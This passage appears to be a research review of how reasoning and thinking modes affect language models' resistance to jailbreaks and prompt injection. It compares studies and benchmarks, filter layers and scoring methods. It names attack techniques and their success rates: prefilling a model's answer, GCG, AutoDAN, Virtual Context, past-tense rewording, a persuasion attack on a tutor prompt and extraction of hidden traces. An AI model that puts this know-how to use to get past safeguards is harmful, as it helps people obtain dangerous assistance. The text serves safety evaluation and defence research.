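*Get RICH or Die Scaling* tested the idea on three related models that accept images, called LLaVA, FARE and Delta2, whose developers had given them no, some and extensive adversarial training. The researchers put an insulting message in an image and used a white-box search to alter the pixels until the model repeated the message. In half the tests, they added a rule to the prompt telling the model to ignore text in the image. They measured the loss on the attacker's message, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce it. After 300 steps, the average losses over two runs were:

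| Model | Adversarial training | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The rule clearly helped only the most robust model, even though the researchers had written the start of each answer to obey the rule and the models only had to avoid adding the attacker's message. But the test varied the rule, not the amount of reasoning.

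A separate test did vary the length of reasoning, using InternVL 3.5, which combines an image encoder with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Longer reasoning made the original model only slightly more robust, but it helped much more after the researchers trained the image encoder to resist attacks. For one attacked photograph of a weevil, the improved model's reasoning trace contained 28 mentions of the insect's distinctive snout. The original model's trace contained four, along with the conclusion that the snout was absent, and the model answered incorrectly. Because the researchers had strengthened the encoder and not the part that reasons, the results are good evidence that the value of reasoning can depend on training elsewhere in the model.

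RICH would explain why longer reasoning helped o1, which had extensive safety training, resist jailbreaks but did little for the refusals of the open-weight models that Wu and colleagues tested. It explains less well why s1-32B became less safe when it reasoned. A model that can't use its rules should gain little from reasoning, but RICH gives no clear reason why it should get worse. Refusal dilution or self-jailbreaking would have to explain the drop in safety.

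Evidence from images may also carry over poorly to text. Altered pixels can stop a model from recognizing what is in a picture, but a model often understands a disguised request and still fails to refuse it. Longer reasoning also hardly changed refusals in the safety-tuned STAR-1 models, which is a further difficulty. To test the explanation fairly on text, researchers would need to measure each model's initial robustness separately and then predict how much it would gain from reasoning. Otherwise, they could explain any failure afterwards by saying the model was not robust enough to begin with.

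### Filters around the model

Someone attacking a commercial service usually has to get past safeguards outside the model as well as the model itself. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (GovAI, August 2026) distinguishes measures inside the model, such as removing dangerous material from its training data and training it to refuse, from deployment measures, such as monitoring and access controls.

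The most important deployment measures for jailbreaks are classifiers. An input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it before the model responds. An output classifier reads the response and can stop it before it reaches the user. Some developers also monitor the reasoning trace. An attack on the whole system succeeds only if it gets past every layer:

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-d_{\text{in}})\times p\times(1-d_{\text{out}})$$

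Here d_in is the share of attacks that the input classifier blocks, p is the success rate of the remaining attacks on the model itself, and d_out is the share of the resulting harmful answers that the output classifier blocks. Suppose p is 40% for two models. If one has no classifiers and the other has an input classifier that blocks 80% and an output classifier that blocks 90%, the measured attack success rates are 40% and 0.8%, and the difference comes entirely from the classifiers.

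Classifiers don't always add this much protection. An attack that disguises both the request and the answer may get past the classifiers that check them, just as Base64 text gets past the filter that can't decode it. Strict classifiers also block more harmless requests.

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced the Safety Index on December 1. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. One of its five evaluations uses common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate risk, because a determined attacker would also run an open-weight model without classifiers. But a gap between a proprietary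 model and an open-weight one may come from the classifiers, so a comparison between two open-weight models is better evidence about their training.

Deployment can also distort a comparison of thinking modes. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested the open-weight Kimi K3 in two configurations. One used the developer's own service, with reasoning on and a filter active. The other used a third-party host, with reasoning off and no such filter. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose thinking makes a model slightly easier to jailbreak, and a filter stops 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed:

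| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 30% | 6% |
| Thinking on | 36% | 7.2% |

With or without the filter, turning thinking on raises the success rate by a fifth. But someone who compared only thinking on with a filter (7.2%) and thinking off without one (30%) would conclude that thinking prevented three quarters of successful attacks.

A commercial model can change after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. Most results stayed about the same between October 6 and November 5, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A change to the filters or the model could cause such a jump. Comparisons of a commercial model with thinking on and off are therefore most reliable when researchers run both tests at the same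 time.

### How widely current systems differ

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked four commercial models under identical conditions in July 2026. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and that finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

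All four come from developers whose leading models reason, so a reasoning trace can't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. But it tested those defences together, so its results don't separate the effect of refusal training from that of filters.

More recent models also differ, though by less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons. For the versions released in November 2026, the rates were:

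| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In Gray Swan's public competition that month, the share of attempts that broke the model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates don't separate the model's own refusals from the effect of any filters.

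Two other tests by FAR.AI show that a model's response to plain requests can reveal little about its safety training. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged. The researchers used DeepSeek's own service, so any filters there failed to stop the attacks.

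In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when they controlled the start of its answer. A company that hosts a model can withhold that control from customers, but anyone with the weights has it. The result doesn't show whether reasoning makes the model harder to jailbreak, because starting its answer may leave it no chance to reason about the request first.

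Both results count against a simple version of the training explanation. Developers had trained these models well enough to refuse nearly every plain request, yet refusal rates fell sharply under attack. Supporters of the explanation can reasonably reply that good safety training must also cover attacks. But they then need a way to identify good training other than the attack success rate, or the explanation becomes circular.

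### Differences at fixed weights

Safety training works by changing a model's weights, so it can't explain why the same weights give different results with more or less reasoning. Researchers found such differences in s1-32B and o1-preview. Unless chance or some other change, such as a different filter or sampling setting, explains these differences, the amount of reasoning must have caused them.

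Defenders of the training explanation can answer that training determines whether reasoning helps or harms. Reasoning may help a model that has learned to apply safety rules, but make a poorly trained model more likely to justify a harmful answer. This is plausible, and RICH makes a similar argument about how much reasoning helps. But anyone who accepts this answer must drop the claim that reasoning itself has no effect, because reasoning would then have an effect that depends on training.

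Supporters of this view can also argue that reasoning matters less than training and deployment in comparisons between products. The gap between o3-mini and R1 was 74 points on cyberattack requests, while turning on normal reasoning changed s1-32B's compliance by 24 points. These figures come from different requests and judges, so the comparison is only rough. A direct test would give one copy of a base model weak safety training and another copy strong safety training, then attack each with thinking on and off. If reasoning doesn't contribute to the gap, the thinking setting should make little difference to either copy. If training determines the effect of reasoning, thinking should help the strongly trained copy more than the weakly trained one, and may make the weakly trained one easier to jailbreak.

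## What matched comparisons show

A matched comparison tests whether a gap in attack success remains when only the model's reasoning differs. With reasoning, attacks should succeed less often if reasoning protects the model, more often if it makes the model more vulnerable, and about as often if safety training and deployment explain the gap. Some researchers have compared a reasoning model with a similar model that doesn't reason, while others have switched thinking on and off in the same model.

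### Three pairs of models

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three pairs of open-weight models, each with a non-reasoning model and a reasoning model: DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and QwQ-32B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B. They tested each model with 35 kinds of attack, called probes, from the security-testing toolkit garak. They sampled each probe three times and counted an attack as successful only if the model fully complied. The average attack success rate was 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the non-reasoning models.

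| Category | Probes | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Persona ("Do Anything Now") | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Malware requests | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

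The overall result depends on how much each category counts. Krishna and colleagues averaged over the probes, so persona prompts make up almost half of the total, while TAP and the suffix attack make up about 3% each. If the seven categories count equally, the average is about 45% with reasoning and 44% without, so the reasoning models look slightly worse. There is no strong reason to prefer either weighting.

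Cross-site scripting alone accounts for about 3.3 points of the average over probes, as much as the whole reported advantage. Those probes test whether a model will write web code that can leak a user's data, which is a security problem, but a different one from getting past a refusal.

The persona, suffix and TAP rows are the closest to jailbreaks as defined here, and the reasoning models did worse on average in all three. If the 19 probes in those rows count equally, the rates are about 42% with reasoning and 36% without. The pairs disagree, though:

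| Attack | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 26.0% → 26.2% | 26.1% → 31.3% | 59.6% → 65.9% |
| Suffix | 0% → 47.4% | 0% → 42.3% | 23.1% → 0% |
| TAP | 3.7% → 81.5% | 40.7% → 81.5% | 48.1% → 25.9% |

Each cell gives the rate for the model without reasoning, then for the reasoning model. The large increases for DeepSeek and Qwen come from one suffix probe and one TAP probe. In the Llama pair, the reasoning model had the lower rate on both probes.

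R1's 81.5% under TAP also seems to rest on few trials. All six TAP rates match a whole number of successes out of 27, with R1 at 22 and V3 at 1. If there were 27 trials per model, the 95% interval is roughly 63% to 92% for R1 and 1% to 18% for V3. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The intervals should be wider if several trials used the same prompt, because those trials tend to succeed or fail together.

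Krishna and colleagues call the TAP probe a "prompt", which suggests that it replayed fixed prompts instead of running a new search against each model. If so, V3's low rate may only mean that those prompts worked poorly on it. Krishna and colleagues also don't say whether garak scored R1's reasoning trace along with its answer.

### Why the pairs don't isolate reasoning

The DeepSeek pair is the best matched, since both models have the same architecture and size. But DeepSeek trained R1 further, which could have changed how it handles harmful requests even before it writes a trace. The Qwen pair compares a model specialised for programming with a general reasoning model. A programming model may be unusually likely to write malware, which could explain part of the drop from 88.6% to 61.7% on those requests. The two Llama models differ in size, and a different company did the later training.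 Either difference could explain why this pair's results on suffixes and TAP were the opposite of the other pairs' results.

The problem can be written as a sum. Let R(w, m) be the attack success rate for weights w in mode m, with w₀ the ordinary model and w₁ the reasoning model:

$$R(w_1,\text{on})-R(w_0,\text{off})=\big[R(w_1,\text{on})-R(w_1,\text{off})\big]+\big[R(w_1,\text{off})-R(w_0,\text{off})\big]$$

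The left side is the measured difference between the two models in a pair. On the right, the first bracket is the effect of thinking with the weights held fixed, and the second is the effect of all the developer's changes to the weights.

Suppose attacks on an ordinary model succeed 20% of the time. Its developer makes a reasoning version with better safety training, and attacks on that version succeed 10% of the time with thinking off and 15% with thinking on. Someone who compares 20% with 15% will conclude that reasoning protects the model, although thinking made it easier to jailbreak. If the reasoning version had worse safety training instead, the same comparison could make reasoning look harmful even if it made the model harder to jailbreak.

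The same mistake occurred in a study of how well models give emotional support, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A comparison between different models had suggested that reasoning hurt. The researchers withdrew that conclusion after switching thinking on and off in 11 models, because none got significantly worse with thinking on.

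### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test with harmful requests on four sizes of Qwen3. They used 1,200 requests from MLCommons's AILuminate safety benchmark and 436 from SORRY-Bench. Each model gave one response per request in each mode, always choosing the most probable next token. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe.

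| Model size | Thinking off | Thinking on | Paired difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 points | 3.9 to 8.4 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 points | 7.1 to 11.4 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 points | 1.5 to 4.9 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points | 0.1 to 3.4 |

The paired difference uses only requests that got a final answer in both modes, so it doesn't exactly match the difference between the two rates.

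Unsafe answers increased at every size, significantly so for the three smaller models. For the 8B model, an exact test gave a p-value of 0.0535, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the interval only just excludes zero. When Latif and colleagues ran a different model twice with the same settings, its unsafe rates also differed between runs, by 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 0.6 on AILuminate. The evidence of harm is therefore weak for the 8B model and much stronger for the smaller ones.

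The net change at 8B is small because many changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The reported interval implies that thinking changed the verdict on about 200 requests, making roughly 112 answers unsafe and 84 safe. Thinking therefore often made the model refuse, as people who think reasoning protects models would expect, but it made the model comply slightly more often.

Thinking may also make Qwen3 more willing to answer in general. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with more requests, both harmless and harmful, when thinking was on. Latif and colleagues used only harmful requests for this comparison, so their results don't show whether the models became worse at recognising harm or just refused fewer requests of every kind.

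The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, thinking raised the 8B model's compliance on that benchmark from 37.1% to 58.6%. With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, the rise on AILuminate was from 3.6% to 9.1%. Thinking made the 8B model less safe under all three judges, by amounts ranging from under 2 points to over 21, though some of this variation comes from the different sets of requests.

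Most of these requests were direct, so the rates mainly measure how often the models answered unaltered requests rather than how well they resisted jailbreaks. Latif and colleagues also tried 20 alterations to the SORRY-Bench requests, including persuasion, slang, translation and ciphers. The most effective alteration for each model succeeded 92.6% to 95.3% of the time with thinking off and 97.9% to 99.1% with it on. Thinking still made the models slightly easier to jailbreak, but an attacker who picked the best alteration would almost always succeed in either mode.

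These rates may overstate the effect of thinking because, for persuasion and writing-style attacks, the judge read the whole response and could have counted harmful text in the reasoning trace as a success. The cipher results are also hard to interpret. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with under 1% of encoded requests on average, but a model that can't follow a cipher gets the same score as one that refuses.

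The results count against the idea that reasoning protects any model that has it. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason about its safety policy, so the results don't contradict the finding that it became harder to attack when it reasoned for longer. They also fit Wu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B refused about as often with a long trace as with a shorter one. Whether Qwen3 writes a trace at all may matter more than how long the trace is.

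### Two versions of OLMo 3

Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, whose developers released copies of the model from each stage of training. The Instruct and Think versions start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Both then go through fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of unsafe answers after each stage:

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
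|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Think was less safe than Instruct after every training stage. The two versions are more closely matched than the Qwen or Llama pair in Krishna and colleagues' study, because they share a base model, size and sequence of stages. But their training data and objectives differ, so the comparison still can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

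Training can greatly change how often a model gives unsafe answers. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, while even the final version of Think did so for 7.6%. The final versions differed by only 3.7 points. Five other versions, which the developers trained with reinforcement learning on different tasks, gave unsafe answers to between 10.3% and 55.7% of requests.

Latif and colleagues then tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer. Its developers had built this reasoning model from Qwen2.5-3B, which doesn't write a trace. Latif and colleagues trained it on 30 prompts, half of them harmful, and rewarded it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the rest. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 16.6% to 10.4%, below Qwen2.5-3B's 12.3%, while its accuracy on maths problems barely changed (from 93.0% to 92.5%).

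Like Yong and Bach's retraining of s1.1-7B, this suggests that reasoning doesn't inevitably make a model give more unsafe answers. The evidence is limited because the same Claude model scored the answers in training and in the final test, so VibeThinker may partly have learned to write answers that this model scores highly. Latif and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't yet properly tested for over-refusal.

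### Thinking mode under attack

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) tested four jailbreak attacks on nine models, using two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, examples of compliance, and Virtual Context, which uses special tokens to make the attacker's text look like the model's own. An answer counted as harmful only if all three judge models agreed that it was.

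Only six of the nine comparisons switch thinking on and off in the same model. They cover the four Qwen3 sizes that Latif and colleagues tested and two commercial models, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and ByteDance's Doubao. These are the Qwen3 results on HarmBench, with thinking off and then on:

| Attack | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79.5% → 88.0% | 26.0% → 47.5% | 18.5% → 25.5% | 13.0% → 26.0% |
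| Examples of compliance | 91.0% → 92.0% | 62.5% → 55.5% | 2.5% → 11.0% | 2.0% → 7.5% |
| AutoDAN | 82.9% → 97.1% | 91.9% → 98.1% | 49.2% → 70.8% | 22.8% → 40.2% |
| Virtual Context | 81.0% → 86.0% | 39.5% → 46.0% | 18.0% → 18.0% | 11.5% → 17.5% |

Across six models and both sets of requests, attacks succeeded more often with thinking on in 41 of 48 comparisons, less often in four and equally often in three. One of the four decreases was large. On AdvBench, thinking lowered the success rate of attacks using examples of compliance on Qwen3-1.7B from 75.6% to 55.2%. The increases for Qwen3-8B are mostly larger than the 1.7 points that Latif and colleagues found for direct requests.

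The exact figures may not be reliable. The AutoDAN rates for Qwen3 on AdvBench and HarmBench differ by at most 0.1 points at every model size. Two different sets of requests are very unlikely to give such similar results, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. The instructions to the judges also include an example of a harmful answer with its reasoning trace. If the judges read the traces in the real test too, some of the increase may come from responses with harmful traces but safe answers.

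For the commercial models, Yang reused prompts that had worked on the open-weight ones. This saved computation, but it could make thinking mode look easier to jailbreak if more of those prompts had worked with thinking on.

The other three comparisons use models with different weights, and their gaps can be far larger than the largest increase from switching on thinking in a single model, which was about 28 points. For example, Virtual Context succeeded 92.0% of the time on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 6.5% on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a difference of over 85 points. Yang notes that the Instruct models had been through alignment training, which probably explains much of the difference.

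Yang also found that harmful answers tended to follow longer traces, and suggests that excessive thinking is a sign of a successful attack. But complying may itself make the traces longer, since a refusal needs little planning.

In a more useful test, Yang changed the traces by adding text to the prompt that made the model treat a promise to check the request's safety as the start of its own reasoning. Without this text, AutoDAN succeeded against Qwen3-8B on HarmBench 22.8% of the time with thinking off and 40.2% with it on. With the text and thinking on, it never succeeded, and GCG's success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 13.0% with thinking off. The same model can therefore be harder to attack with thinking on than off, if the trace starts with a safety check.

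This doesn't show that the protection requires reasoning, because Yang didn't test a similar instruction with thinking off. A plain instruction in the prompt to give a safe answer also worked well with thinking on, reducing AutoDAN's success rate to 10.8%. Both test sets contain only harmful requests, so the model may also have refused harmless ones much more often.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

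Results from Qwen3's smaller versions may not hold for the strongest commercial models. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published its results in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public service, mostly with reasoning on, and repeated some tests with reasoning off. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models for the exercise.

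One jailbreak test used 60 StrongREJECT questions, each altered in about 20 ways, and scored the models with goodness@0.1. The Claude models and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini resisted most attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't write a reasoning trace, did clearly worse. This supports the view that reasoning protects models, but the comparison has the same weakness as Krishna and colleagues' pairs, because the models also differ in their safety training.

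o3 and o4-mini also scored higher than the Claude models. When OpenAI's researchers read the responses, they concluded that most of this difference came from errors by the automatic grader. In one example, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly, and the grader marked that as safe. Opus 4 instead explained lawful ways to screen tenants and how to comply with fair housing law, and the grader marked that as a failure. These errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. OpenAI had little incentive to correct a result that favoured its own models, which makes this conclusion more credible.

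Some of Claude's failures were grading errors, but others were real. Both Claude models were most vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense, which o3 resisted better. They sometimes answered a question about tactics for promoting racism as if it were about history. All of these models used reasoning, so whether a model reasons can't explain the difference.

In another test, the system prompt told the model to act as a maths tutor and guide a student without giving the answer. The user then tried to talk it into giving the answer. OpenAI reports that the Claude models did better with reasoning off. In the comparison it describes in most detail, Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin, but the two differ in model as well as in reasoning.

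The tutor result is surprising because the prompt stated the rule, and Wu and colleagues had found that longer reasoning helped models follow stated rules despite injected instructions. The most successful attack was a calm claim to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, which fooled all but one of the models. Reasoning might help a model accept such a plausible excuse. But o3 and o4-mini did very well on the same test, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model easier to persuade. The test involved no harmful requests.

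People who test newer models tend to assume that reasoning helps them resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology paper for FAR.AI's leaderboard, states that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak because they have more opportunity to notice an attack and apply their policies. This is one reason it gives for testing most models at a high level. Testing of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol started at medium, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either. If the assumption is right, the medium setting didn't give these two models an unfair advantage.

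### What a thinking switch changes besides reasoning

Switching off thinking can change more than the reasoning trace, even when the weights stay the same. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), developers usually create the two modes by adding control words to prompts and fine-tuning the model on examples of each mode. The model therefore learns two ways of responding, and its safety training may cover one better than the other. If most examples of refusals had no trace, the model might refuse less often with thinking on, even if reasoning itself didn't weaken refusals. A developer could check this by training both modes on the same number of safety examples and repeating the comparison.

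Qwen3 can also reason step by step in its answer when thinking is off, so the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning on requests that require it.

Thinking also affects which responses researchers can score, because a model that reaches its token limit before finishing its trace gives no final answer. This rarely happened with Qwen3 in Latif and colleagues' tests, where it finished at least 98% of the time. But VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. If the missing answers count as safe, its unsafe rate falls to 11.7%. That 6.6-point difference is larger than the change thinking made to the results of the two larger Qwen3 models.

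On a commercial service, filters can also cause differences that appear to come from the reasoning-effort setting. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded on 14% of HarmBench requests with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, 23% at low effort and 0% at medium. At medium effort, OpenAI's service rejected most of the prompts with an error message and returned no output from the model. The researchers suspect a filter, so the 0% is weak evidence about whether GPT-5's reasoning would have led it to refuse.

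Filters can also leave very little difference to measure. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.8. With thinking on, safeguards reduced the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. With safeguards on and thinking off, the rate was zero. Once safeguards were in place, switching off thinking could lower the rate by at most 0.5 percentage points, compared with the 31-point drop from the safeguards. However, an attack on a web-browsing agent differs from a jailbreak.

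Finally, the software that runs a model can affect a comparison in ways that are hard to notice. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested an attack on an agent's memory using Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The attack failed in all 40 runs, succeeded in all 40 runs two months later, and failed in all seven runs of a later repeat. A comparison based only on the successful runs would have made thinking look highly protective, so researchers should repeat the test with thinking on and off after restarting the software.

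## Whether harmful reasoning and the quality of harmful answers should count

Most of the comparisons so far judged only the final answer. But a reasoning model can write something harmful in its trace and then refuse, and researchers disagree on whether that counts as a successful attack. Success rates also weight all harmful answers equally, although one jailbroken model may give a vague hint and another complete instructions. Counting harmful reasoning or grading how harmful the answers are can change which model looks safer.

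### Three ways to score a response

Latif and colleagues, who switched thinking on and off in Qwen3, define three scores. Each uses a judge, h, which returns 1 if a text gives substantive help with the harmful request and 0 if it doesn't. With z for the trace and y for the final answer, the scores are

$$\text{Ans}=h(y),\qquad \text{Any}=\max\{h(z),\,h(y)\},\qquad \text{Full}=h(z,y)$$

Ans scores only the final answer. For Any, the judge reads the trace and the answer separately, and the response counts as unsafe if either one is. For Full, the judge reads the whole output at once and gives one verdict. If the model never finishes its trace, Ans leaves the response out, while Any and Full still score the trace.

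Take the model that must never reveal how a detective film ends. Suppose it writes in its trace, "The gardener did it, as the greenhouse scene shows, but I'm not allowed to tell the user", and then politely refuses. The first row below scores this response, and the other two give variations for comparison:

| What the model writes | Ans | Any | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the culprit in the trace, then refuses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
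| Only recalls the rule in the trace, then refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only recalls the rule in the trace, then names the culprit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Full score in the first row depends on the judge following its instructions to count actionable harmful content anywhere in the output. Judges don't always do this. Latif and colleagues' judge marked 41 of 1,600 VibeThinker-3B responses unsafe when it scored the answer alone but safe when it scored the full response, even though the full response includes the answer. The judge also received at most 6,000 characters of any text, the first 4,000 and the last 2,000, so it could miss harmful material in the middle of a long trace.

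The choice of score made a clear difference for Qwen3:

| Model size | Rise in Ans with thinking on | Rise in Any with thinking on | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 6.2 points | 10.0 points | 43.2% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 9.2 points | 13.4 points | 33.4% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 3.2 points | 6.5 points | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 1.7 points | 5.2 points | 15.5% | 20.0% |

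For the 8B model, the evidence that thinking does harm is weak under Ans but strong under Any. Part of the larger rise under Any comes from its definition, because turning thinking on gives the judge a trace as well as an answer in which to find something harmful. With thinking off, there is no trace, so Any equals Ans.

At every model size, the traces were unsafe less often than the answers. The figures for the 8B model imply that about 60 of its 1,636 responses had a harmful trace without a harmful answer, and about 130 had a harmful answer after a trace the judge considered safe. A monitor that read only this model's traces would therefore miss many harmful answers. A trace may contain only a plan, with the harmful details left for the answer.

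### Why longer traces contain more harm

Wu and colleagues measured the steady refusal rates with longer reasoning on final answers only. When they scored the reasoning traces alone, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points as the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, which they call an inverse scaling law. The fall was steeper for prompt injection, where the robustness of a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 dropped from about 90% to below 20%.

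Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to write something harmful. Suppose each token has a probability of at least p of being harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that one token is harmless is then at most 1 − p, and the chance that L tokens in a row are harmless is at most (1 − p)^L. Therefore

$$P(\text{harm within } L \text{ tokens}) \;\ge\; 1-(1-p)^L$$

If p is 0.0001, or one token in 10,000, the bound is 1% at 100 tokens, about 10% at 1,000 and about 80% at 16,000.

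The score rises with trace length largely because of how it works. If a trace counts as unsafe when any part of it is harmful, lengthening it can add harmful content but can't remove any. The same would apply to a long answer from a model that doesn't reason. The rise therefore doesn't show that the model's judgement gets worse as it thinks, though its size does show how much harmful material a reader of the trace could find.

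The result for harmful requests is somewhat more informative. GPT-4o-mini classified the text as complying or refusing, so a trace that began badly could still count as a refusal if the model later refused. But a trace of 100 tokens may do little more than restate the request, so robustness may start high only because the trace is too short to contain anything harmful.

The bound also assumes that the risk per token never falls below p. This is doubtful, because a model that has decided to refuse may be very unlikely to write instructions afterwards. Ri and colleagues found that models had usually settled on refusing or complying after the first fifth of the trace. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in traces, describes two patterns that don't fit a constant risk. Some models override their safety rules gradually, and others switch abruptly to planning something harmful.

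Suppose instead that only a share c of traces ever head towards compliance, and that only those carry a risk per token:

$$P(\text{harm within } L \text{ tokens}) = c\,\big[1-(1-p)^L\big]$$

With c = 0.3 and p = 0.001, the probability of harm rises from 3% at 100 tokens to 30% at 16,000. A constant risk of 0.00002 for all traces gives almost the same rise, from 0.2% to 27%. But the two accounts differ at other lengths:

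| Trace length | Constant risk in every trace | Risk in 30% of traces |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.2% | 3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 8% | 29% |
| 16,000 tokens | 27% | 30% |
| 64,000 tokens | 72% | 30% |

Researchers could tell them apart by recording where harmful content first appears in each trace. If traces that are still harmless after 4,000 tokens almost never become harmful later, reasoning past that point adds little risk.

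### When hiding the trace helps

Whether a harmful trace matters depends on what the attacker wants and can see. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who injects a prompt usually wants to change the model's output, so the attack does little damage if the model only considers the injected instruction in its trace. In prompt extraction, a secret is lost as soon as it appears in a visible trace, even if the model repeats it only as a reminder not to reveal it. In a jailbreak, an attacker who can read the trace can use any harmful instructions in it, even if the final answer is a refusal.

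If the developer hides the trace, harmful reasoning followed by a refusal normally gives the attacker nothing, so Ans is the right score. Any is the better score for an open-weight model, since whoever runs it can read everything it writes. Researchers usually can't apply Any to commercial models because they can't see the full traces. Comparing an open-weight model's Any score with a commercial model's Ans score would be unfair, because only the open-weight model would be marked down for harmful reasoning.

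Hiding the trace doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons, because an unsafe tool call takes effect whether or not anyone reads the trace. Wu and colleagues gave open-weight models instructions for calling tools from within the trace, then tested them with injected commands. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. These models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning, so the test shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in commercial agents.

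Attackers can also try to make a model reveal its hidden trace. Wu and colleagues cite a Gray Swan competition in which people succeeded at least 10 times each with o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The success rate was low (at least one in 800), and the trace would also have to contain something harmful to help a jailbreaker. But people made those attempts by hand, and an automated search might do better.

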